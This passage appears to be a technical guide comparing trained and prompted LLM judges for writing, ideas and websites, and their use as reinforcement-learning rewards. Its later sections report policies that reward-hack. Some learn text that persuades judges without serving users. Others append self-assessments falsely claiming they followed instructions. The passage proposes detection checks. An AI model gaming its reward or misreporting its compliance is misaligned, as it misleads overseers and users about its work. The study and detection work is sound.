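A second test of writing preferences seems to show that scalar models can't judge writing at all. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which include poems, fiction, scripts, speeches, advertisements and meeting minutes. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators used written guidelines to rate the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 for original work good enough to publish. The test includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point.

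Ying and colleagues aimed to leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect between the texts in each pair. They describe the pairs as matched for length, but the match is loose, because the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

The reported average agreement is 52.7% for scalar models and 53.9% for prompted judges. The 81.8% reported for generative reward models is also presented as an average, but it comes from one model in one language.

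| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 7B | Trained, reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Trained, reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Trained, reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
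| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | Prompted | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The three generative reward models average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. Two of them do no better in English than RM-Mistral, the best scalar model. The third scores 19 points higher than a model from the same family that is twice its size. This is surprising enough that someone should repeat the test before a developer relies on the result.

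The scalar average also has problems. AceMath was built to score solutions to math problems, so its poor performance on poetry doesn't show how well scalar models trained on writing perform. Its English results also match the Skywork Gemma model's to the decimal in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average. Two unrelated models would almost never produce so many identical figures, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Without those two rows, the English average for scalar models rises from 52.3% to about 58%. RM-Mistral scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, which is far above chance, although Ying and colleagues describe the scalar average as indistinguishable from chance.

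They also emphasize how much each model's accuracy varies between genres. On Chinese poetry, for example, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork's Gemma model scored 81.8%. But nearly all the published figures for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it was tested on about 11 pairs. AceMath may have got two of them right and Skywork's model nine.

The result for o3 in Chinese is more informative, because 42.0% on 600 pairs is clearly below chance. Unless many of its verdicts were unreadable, o3 tended to favour the texts that the annotators had rejected. A consistent difference from the annotators' preferences is easier to correct than random choice, for example with the reweighting method described earlier.

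### The same test in both orders

Ying and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the texts in their protocol for prompted judges. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used 263 of the pairs in their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, and ran newer models on them in both orders. A judge that picks a different text when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two runs, so we can calculate its accuracy on the pairs where it was consistent from the published figures.

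| Prompted judge | Agreement | Choice changed with the order | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 54.9% |

GPT-5.2 changed its choice on nearly half of the pairs when the order was swapped. It was right on only 54.9% of the pairs where it was consistent, so position bias doesn't fully explain its score. Giving it a rubric raised its agreement to 57.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually chose by position, but it was right on 72 of the 100 pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. A developer could use its consistent verdicts and send the other pairs to a person.

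The margin of error is about six points, so the order of the models in the middle of the table means little. The 11-point lead of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, over GPT-5.2 is more likely to be real. Neither model was trained on these preferences, so general ability is evidently a poor guide to how well a model predicts literary taste. Beating GPT-5.2 on creative writing is therefore weak evidence that a trained judge is good.

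### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

On LitBench, training a judge to reason lowered its agreement from 78% to 72%. Ying and colleagues, however, concluded from their own results that a model may need to reason before judging subjective quality.

The main reason for the disagreement is that only Fein and colleagues trained their judges on data that matched the test. The scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench were off-the-shelf models trained to recognize helpful chat responses or correct mathematics. Their scores show that such training transfers badly to creative writing, but don't measure how well a scalar model can learn writing preferences from examples.

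Research ideas provide a cleaner demonstration. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the 26 million curated general pairs described earlier. Given two ideas, it correctly predicted which one reviewers had preferred 50.4% of the time. The team then trained their own scalar model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 19,670 pairs of research ideas, and it scored 67.3%. The models were the same type and size and neither wrote out its reasoning, so the difference must come mostly from the training pairs.

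The two studies also trained their judges to reason in different ways. The LitBench judge learned to imitate rationales from GPT-4.1, so it may have picked up GPT-4.1's preferences as well. When prompted as a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with Reddit voters 70.2% of the time. RM-R1's training included reinforcement learning, which rewards any reasoning that leads to the right verdict. This difference can't explain the 81.8% score, because the other two RM-R1 models also reason and score about 20 points lower.

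Labels from different sources may also favour different judging methods. RM-R1 writes a rubric before it compares two creative texts, and the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench also worked from written criteria, but Reddit voters had no such criteria. A reader who upvotes a story because the last line made them laugh hasn't weighed imagery against structure. Weighing them in writing may lead a judge to the wrong answer when it would otherwise have chosen correctly.

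Other evidence on whether reasoning helps judges is mixed. In *MENLO*, judges trained with reinforcement learning to reason before grading beat versions trained with SFT to give only grades, by 2.5 points with one base model and 6.3 with another. The difference in training method could also explain these gains. Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking prompted judges for a rationale didn't consistently improve their agreement with people, and that the judges often wrote rationales supporting their wrong verdicts. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between a prompted model's reasoning ability and its accuracy.

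Settling the question would require training a scalar model and a reasoning judge on the same writing pairs, using reinforcement learning for the reasoning judge, and testing both on readers' votes and expert ratings. Until then, a developer with thousands of matching pairs can start with a scalar model, which is simpler and was at least as accurate in the one creative-writing test where both kinds of judge were trained on matching data.

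### Languages, research ideas and websites

The table shows the four studies that tested a trained judge on the same kind of preferences it was trained on. The fourth column gives the best prompted language model in each study.

| Task | Trained judge | Agreement | Best prompted model | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | Llama 8B, scalar | 78% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73% | 2,480 |
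| Responses in 47 language varieties | Llama 4 Scout, generative | 62.6% | GPT-4.1, 59.2% | 1,766 |
| Research ideas, judged by peer review | Qwen3 8B, scalar | 67.8% | Qwen3.8-27B, 62.8% | 1,580 |
| Research ideas, judged by citations | Qwen3 8B, scalar | 72.4% | GPT-5.5, 58.8% | 827 |
| Websites | Qwen3.5 9B, scalar | 70.2% | Gemini 3 Flash, 69.1% | 6,858 |

In *MENLO*, native speakers graded pairs of responses from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local culture or local factual accuracy. The judge graded the same pairs, and the test measured how often its grades produced the same outcome as the human grades (a win, a loss or a tie). Training used fewer than 5,000 pairs and gave the judge one point for each exact grade, half a point for a grade one step off, and an extra point for ranking the two responses correctly or recognizing a tie. This raised Llama 4 Scout from 56.3% to 62.6%. A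 four-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 60.0%, about level with GPT-4.1. Because there are three possible outcomes, 62.6% is further above chance here than it would be in the other rows.

The averages hide large differences between languages. The small Qwen judge scored 82.1% in Turkish and 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali, though some of that gap is chance because each language had fewer than 40 test pairs. Training only on English pairs made the judge worse overall than no training, so a developer who needs a judge for 47 languages can't collect labels in just one. Training also did little to improve the small judge's knowledge of local facts.

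The research-idea results have the widest margins and need the most qualification. Xin and colleagues used a language model to reduce each paper to a short anonymous proposal. In the peer-review pairs, a conference had accepted one paper and rejected the other. In the citation pairs, two similar papers had appeared within three months of each other, and one had gathered citations at least twice as fast. A good idea can become a badly executed paper, so neither outcome measures the idea alone. When people compared the proposals directly on 200 sampled items, the idea they judged better came from the more successful paper 84.5% of the time.

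The comparison also put the frontier models at a disadvantage because they scored each idea separately. GPT-4.1's results in *MENLO* show how much this can hurt a prompted model's performance. The trained scalar model also scores ideas separately, but it learned to do so from pairs. Some of its training labels came from language-model judges, so it partly reflects their preferences.

Xin and colleagues added a more direct test, in which each judge chose the best of seven machine-written ideas on 60 topics and two experts compared the choices. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the trained judge's choice to GPT-5.5's 63.3% of the time, which wasn't statistically significant, and to GLM-5.2's 68.8% of the time, which was borderline significant. The trained judge may well be better at choosing ideas, but probably by less than its 10-to-14-point lead over GPT-5.5 on accepted and cited papers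 suggests.

The narrowest margin is on the website votes that Chi and colleagues collected, described in the first section. They report the trained model's agreement as 70.2% in one place and 70.8% in another, so its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is between one and two points. The lead was larger when both judges saw only the source code, with at least 68.2% for the trained model and 65.6% for Gemini. Adding recordings of an agent using each site helped Gemini more than the trained model. Giving a prompted judge better evidence takes no labels, so it is worth trying before training a judge. It doesn't always work, though, and the recordings made no significant difference to GPT 5.6 Luna.

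In a separate experiment on games, increasing the size of the base model from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the trained model's agreement from 70.2% to 71.4%.

### When people and frontier judges value different things

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to question the assumption made so far that a judge is better if it agrees with people more often. On the DSArena site, users upload a dataset and a question, two anonymous models each write a full analysis, and the user votes. The team took 500 of these votes and had three recent models judge the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. These differences are well within the margin of error of about four points. The study didn't include a trained judge.

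Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges more often favoured analyses that had run more tools, and their explanations stressed validation and statistical support. In 37 pairs, all three judges considered one report more correct and the other better illustrated. The judges chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these pairs, and users chose it in 40.5%. In one survival analysis, a user preferred the report with better charts, while two of the judges pointed out that the other report was more careful not to treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same.

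The judges decided which report was more correct and could be wrong, and 37 pairs is a small sample. But if the judges are mostly right, a reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour charts over sound statistics, and would therefore agree with the votes more often than a frontier judge does. Sun and colleagues suggest combining human preferences with automated checks or judges' verdicts on rigour. A short story has no equivalent of a mishandled significance test, so readers' votes are a safer training target for short stories than for data analysis.

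The disagreements also affect rankings. Sun and colleagues ranked 12 models by the users' votes and then by each judge's. The users' ranking correlated at 0.64 with Claude Sonnet 5.5's and at 0.46 with GPT-5.6 Luna's. A developer who uses one of these judges to choose between models could pick a different model than users would.

### Where frontier judges lead

Trained judges tend to lose their advantage over frontier models on data unlike their training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024), Hui Huang and colleagues tested fine-tuned judges, including JudgeLM and PandaLM, which could match or beat GPT-4 on data like their own but fell behind it on other kinds of evaluation. They concluded that fine-tuning had turned the models into task-specific classifiers.

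Xin and colleagues tested several judges, including SciJudge, which was trained to predict which of two papers would be cited more. SciJudge scored 60.6% on the citation pairs, the best of the 23 existing evaluators, but 51.6% on the peer-review pairs. GPT-5.5, which was prompted, scored slightly lower on the citation pairs, at 58.8%, but did about as well on the peer-review pairs, at 58.0%.

General-purpose reward models do no better on unfamiliar subjects. None of the eight that Xin and colleagues tested exceeded 52% accuracy on either kind of research-idea pair, while every prompted model except the small Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 56%. When one idea came from a person and the other from a language model, experts usually preferred the person's. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 79% of these pairs and the general-purpose reward models on between 8% and 41%, so the reward models favored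 machine-written ideas. On WritingPreferenceBench, prompted versions of Doubao 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat six of the seven trained reward models in English. Gemini-2.5-Flash also averaged higher than Rubric-ARROW in the comparison described earlier.

The usefulness of a trained judge therefore depends on the task it was trained for. A judge trained on Reddit stories is a reasonable candidate for grading Reddit stories. For grading cover letters, a developer without labelled cover letters is better off starting with a prompted frontier model. A general reward model downloaded from a leaderboard is a poor substitute unless it passes a test on the developer's own examples.

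It is also unclear how large the advantage of matching data would be against the best current models. None of the four teams that trained judges for their own tasks compared them with the strongest model available at the time. Chi and colleagues deliberately chose inexpensive models, and Xin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 although GPT-5.6 was already out. Newer models don't necessarily predict taste better, as GPT-5.2's results on creative writing show, but a five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not hold against current ones.

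Together AI claims that open models it fine-tuned as judges outperform GPT-5.2. The results above make that plausible for data that resembles the training set, but Together AI sells fine-tuning and profits if developers believe the claim. A developer can check such a claim by running both judges on about 500 human-labelled pairs from the intended task, showing each pair in both orders. That is enough to detect a lead of eight or nine points with some confidence, but not a lead of two or three.

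## Using a trained judge as the reward in reinforcement learning

A judge that beats frontier models on held-out pairs can still be a poor reward. The pairs in a test set are fixed, but a policy in training keeps generating new responses and shifts toward the kinds that score well. If the judge overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common, even if it was too rare in the judge's data for anyone to notice.

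### How a policy finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge of lighthouse stories agrees with readers on 90% of ordinary pairs, but adds three points to any story that ends by explaining its moral, while readers take off one point. Only 1% of the stories in its training and test data end this way, so about 2% of test pairs contain exactly one such story. Even if the judge gets all of those pairs wrong, its agreement falls only to 0.98 × 90% ≈ 88%.

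GRPO can find the flaw quickly. A group of eight stories has an 8% chance of including at least one with a moral. If that story scores 8 and the other seven score 5, its advantage is +2.65 and theirs is −0.38. The update makes morals more common in later groups. The table assumes that stories without a moral average 5 points with both the judge and the readers.

| Stories with a moral | Judge's average score | Readers' average score | Agreement on pairs of the policy's own stories |
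|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 88% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 4.9 | 74% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 100% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 90% |

Agreement recovers at the end because both stories in each pair the judge compares are then moralizing. Collecting new labels on pairs from the final policy would therefore not reveal the problem, but comparing its stories with the starting policy's would.

A toy experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had a similar result. The reward model ranked the starting policy's outputs accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose and then fell until the researchers retrained the reward model on newer outputs.

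### Over-optimization and the amount of preference data

Reward over-optimization occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. Measuring it with people would require a great many labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters instead of human judgments. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this model and used those labels to train smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small models and measured the policies' quality with the large one.

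They related quality to how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible responses. For a policy that samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward:

reference reward = d(α − βd)

The reference reward rises until d = α/2β and then falls. In reinforcement learning, it followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more data both improved results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Penalizing movement away from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the reference reward at any given distance from that policy.

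Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*:

largest achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

With M comparisons, allowing a KL divergence K beyond roughly log M brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. The full theory includes a factor for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, which is hard to know, so a developer can't get a value for K directly from the theory.

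Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gain, though log M alone fitted almost as well. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises it by less than 4%. The tests selected or reweighted finished responses and didn't use human labels, so they don't show that the rule holds when a policy is trained or when people label the comparisons.

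### Judges with and without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason make better rewards. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose written reasoning other models can learn from. The experiment had four steps:

1. The reference judge scored responses from the Tulu 3 preference data from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
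2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned from the scores alone, through SFT. The reasoning judges, which had up to eight billion parameters, learned from the reference judge's reasoning and scores through SFT, then trained further with GRPO.
3. Three policies with four to eight billion parameters trained with GRPO against these judges, for up to 1,200 steps.
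4. The training judge and the reference judge both scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first, then fell sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

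Policies trained with the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, only made the decline in scores less severe. The table compares the other judges, with agreement given as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
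|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Fail to reach high levels |
| 8B, short reasoning copied (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Worse than with medium-length reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning copied (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
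| 8B, long reasoning copied (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 4B, long reasoning copied | 85.9 | Keep rising |

Agreement predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it got worse, while those trained with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge kept improving.

But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had raised their scores by learning to write text that persuades language-model judges without giving users what they asked for. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to guard against such outputs, but the judge still gave them high scores.

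The effect also held with a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, it preferred the eight-billion-parameter Llama policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. A pairwise reasoning judge produced a similar result, but training took roughly six times as long.

The reasoning judges may have copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge also fooled the large one. The non-reasoning judges perhaps had more weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so it could detect when a policy exploited them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They attribute the reasoning judges' advantage to the more detailed supervision that reasoning provides.

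All the labels came from gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment is better evidence about judge size and reasoning than about human preference data. A judge trained on readers' choices couldn't copy a teacher model's weaknesses, but it would have its own. Nobody has run the same comparison with human labels.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

Rubrics don't solve the problem either. ReVeR, which Liu and Wang released in October 2026, pairs a rubric writer with a pointwise judge, both built on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The writer sees only the prompt, and the judge can run short programs, for example to count words. Both first learned from rubrics and judgments that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote without seeing which response was preferred. The preference labels were used only to discard examples where DeepSeek's scores disagreed with them.

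Liu and Wang then trained the writer with GRPO, rewarding a rubric if it led the judge to score the preferred response higher. The table compares ReVeR before and after this training with two earlier rubric systems. Rubric match is an F1 score, which combines the share of experts' criteria that a rubric covers with the share of the rubric's criteria that experts also wrote.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on preference pairs | Rubric match on chat prompts | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
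|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM 8B | 63.9% | 22.8 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM 8B | 66.3% | 23.6 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR before GRPO | 68.1% | 32.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR after GRPO | 69.1% | 27.0 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

This stage made the rubrics more accurate on preference pairs but less like the experts'. On prompts with explicit instructions, the match fell further, from 46.3 to 38.1. Much of the change is due to ties, for which the rubric writer received no reward. Two responses often tie on a yes-or-no requirement, such as writing entirely in Spanish, but rarely on a general quality such as accuracy, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The writer therefore learned to include general qualities more often and leave out some of the explicit requirements.

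The more accurate rubrics led to a slightly better policy with GRPO and a slightly worse one with DPO, but both differences are small enough to be noise. Rubric-ARM is clearer evidence that a more accurate judge is not always a more useful reward. It was more accurate than Rubric-RM, but the policy trained on it with GRPO scored lower overall than the untrained policy. The trained policy gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, or 2.5 after a correction for style, but its score on a test of following detailed instructions fell from 51.7 to 39.3.

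The Rubric-ARM policy had learned to endorse its own responses. Of its 541 responses to the IFEval prompts, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 for the untrained policy, and 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. When a judge checks a word limit with a program, such a claim doesn't affect the result. Xu and colleagues had reported gains from GRPO with Rubric-ARM on a different mix of tests, so the policy's behavior here may depend on the training setup.

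*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar mismatch among judges of different sizes. Each judge is a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state of an unchanged Qwen3 model and estimates the probability that a response meets a criterion, without writing a verdict. GPT-4o labeled the probes' training data and scored the finished policies. The starting policy scored 0.232 on science questions.

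| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Using the most accurate probe as the reward produced the worst policy. This may be because the larger probes gave many of the policy's responses scores close to the maximum, so GRPO had little difference between scores to learn from. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe also beat the judge that wrote out its verdicts, which needed 10.7 times as much computing time for judging.

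In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 72 of 100 prompts, so the improvement wasn't limited to GPT-4o's judgments. They didn't compare the policies trained with different judges, and the experiment covers only one policy model and one kind of task.

A judge can also apply a rubric accurately and still reward worse responses if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b to check the rubric criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria every 25 training steps.

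The share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. Even with gpt-oss-120b, frontier judges comparing responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

The damage depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics for medical consultations raised coverage by five points and lowered appropriateness by 28. Two judges from different model families, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model for consultations but the trained one for dialogue and writing.

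### How well benchmarks predict policy quality

Developers often choose a reward model from a leaderboard. *RewardBench 2* is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with results from choosing the best of 16 responses.

The benchmark predicts results in reinforcement learning much less well. Its developers used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, an older method than GRPO. Reward models with low scores tended to train worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. Results also fell when a reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. The developers therefore recommend reusing a good reward model's training recipe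 rather than the model itself.

The *RewardBench 2* advice partly conflicts with the earlier evidence that a judge can pass hidden preferences to a student built on the same base model. A developer who follows it has more reason to check the policy with a judge from another model family.

PPE, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), is the benchmark most closely linked to human opinion. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO using nine reward models in turn, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena. PPE scores correlated at 0.77 with the policies' rankings, while the original RewardBench predicted them poorly. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the rankings better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the judge is weak. However, nine models is a small sample,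 and DPO gives a policy fewer chances to exploit the judge than GRPO does.

Two judges with nearly identical benchmark scores can also have opposite effects on the policies they train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason. Their scores differed by less than a point on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE. When each served as the reward for the same Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

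A plausible explanation is that judges can reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. When Gemini 3 Pro checked the judges' rationales on HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. If a judge picks the kinder reply because it has bullet points, a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to add bullet points. The comparison covers only two judges, so this explanation isn't established.

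Accuracy also counts every error equally, although some have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting errors by the harm they do. The weighted score usually predicts policy quality better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. A benchmark can therefore rule out bad reward models, but choosing among the good ones requires short training runs.

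### Checks during training

The most useful check is a second judge that is not used in training and is chosen for its independence, as in the audit described earlier. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another family grades the policy alongside the training judge every 20 steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. A widening gap between the two scores is the warning sign. If either judge is consistently too generous, the gap will be large from the start but won't grow. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from a judge in the training judge's own family showed the decline but understated it.

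If a frontier model serves as the second judge, the developer still depends on it but calls it far less often. Checking 300 responses at 20 points in a run takes 6,000 calls, compared with the 80,000 scores in the first section's GRPO example.

People should compare responses too, because the outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1. At a few points in the run, readers can pick the better of two responses, one from the starting policy and one from the current policy, shown in random order. They shouldn't see the rubric, or they may overlook whatever it omits. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the comparison can catch a collapse but not a slow decline.

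The developer can track length and style with little effort by plotting average length, the share of responses with lists or headings, and the share that end with self-praise. The last figure would have revealed the change in the Rubric-ARM policy, in which summaries and self-assessments rose from 2% of responses to 25%. A change in style isn't necessarily bad, but it helps the developer choose which responses to show to readers. The developer should also plot the spread of scores within each group, because the larger probes' scores varied too little for GRPO.

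The developer should set a stopping rule before the run begins. One reasonable rule is to stop when the second judge's score hasn't improved for four checks in a row, then go back to the checkpoint with the best score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward had kept rising. The best score among 20 checkpoints will be partly due to luck, so the final comparison needs new prompts.

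Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

A sudden jump in judge scores is a reason to pause the run and read the responses, as is a stall or a drop. In the failure that Liu and colleagues found, the policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their scores from both judges shot up. A rule that reacts only to stalled or falling scores would have missed this failure.

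## The cost of building, running and renewing a judge

A developer pays for a trained judge mostly before it gives its first verdict, and for a frontier judge every time it gives one. The trained judge becomes cheaper once it has handled enough calls to recover the cost of building it:

break-even calls = fixed cost / (price of a frontier call − cost of a call to the trained judge)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 new preference labels cost $5 each, training costs $2,000, a frontier call costs $0.01 and a call to the trained judge costs $0.001. The fixed cost is $52,000 and each call saves $0.009, so the judge breaks even after about 5.8 million calls. Labels account for 96% of the fixed cost. If existing public pairs suit the task, only the $2,000 for training remains, and break-even falls to about 222,000 calls. But GPT models labeled many of the public pairs, so a developer who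 uses them may save money but depend more on those models.

### Current prices

A price of $0.01 per frontier call is realistic for OpenAI's largest model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid an average of $0.012 per judgment for GPT-6 Astra, with low reasoning effort and no explanation. Laskar and colleagues, who ranked judges of customer-service tasks, paid only $0.002 per judgment for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $0.0003 for GPT-6 Luna. With new labels, the trained judge would need 52 million calls to pay for itself against Gemini 3.8 Flash and would never do so against GPT-6 Luna. The developer should therefore compare it with the cheapest prompted judge that is accurate enough for the task.

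The price of a call depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. The table is based on an assumed 2,000 input tokens per comparison of two stories, plus either 20 output tokens for a bare verdict or 1,000 for reasoning. It uses list prices from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The break-even point is calculated for a judge trained on new labels, at an assumed price of $0.001 per call.

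| Prompted judge | Price per million tokens, input and output | Verdict only | With reasoning | Break-even calls, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $0.021 | $0.070 | 750,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $0.017 | $0.056 | 950,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.004 | $0.014 | 4.0 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.0007 | Never |

Two discounts can lower these prices. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal rate for cached input, which helps when eight calls share the same instructions and prompt. Anthropic lists batch processing at half its standard rate. Batches suit labelling data or testing a finished policy, but not GRPO training, which can't make its next update until the scores arrive.

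The other assumptions also look reasonable. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) lists hosted gpt-oss-120b at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, or $0.0009 for a comparison with reasoning. A fine-tuned copy may cost more if it needs its own hardware. Liu and colleagues used roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours to train each reasoning judge, which comes to $1,600 to $3,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. Their non-reasoning judges took only 80 to 160 GPU-hours.

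The cost of a label depends mostly on reading time. The two lighthouse stories total 1,300 words, which take about five minutes to read. At $30 an hour, that reading time costs $2.60 for one annotator and about $5 for two. Short chat replies would cost less to label.

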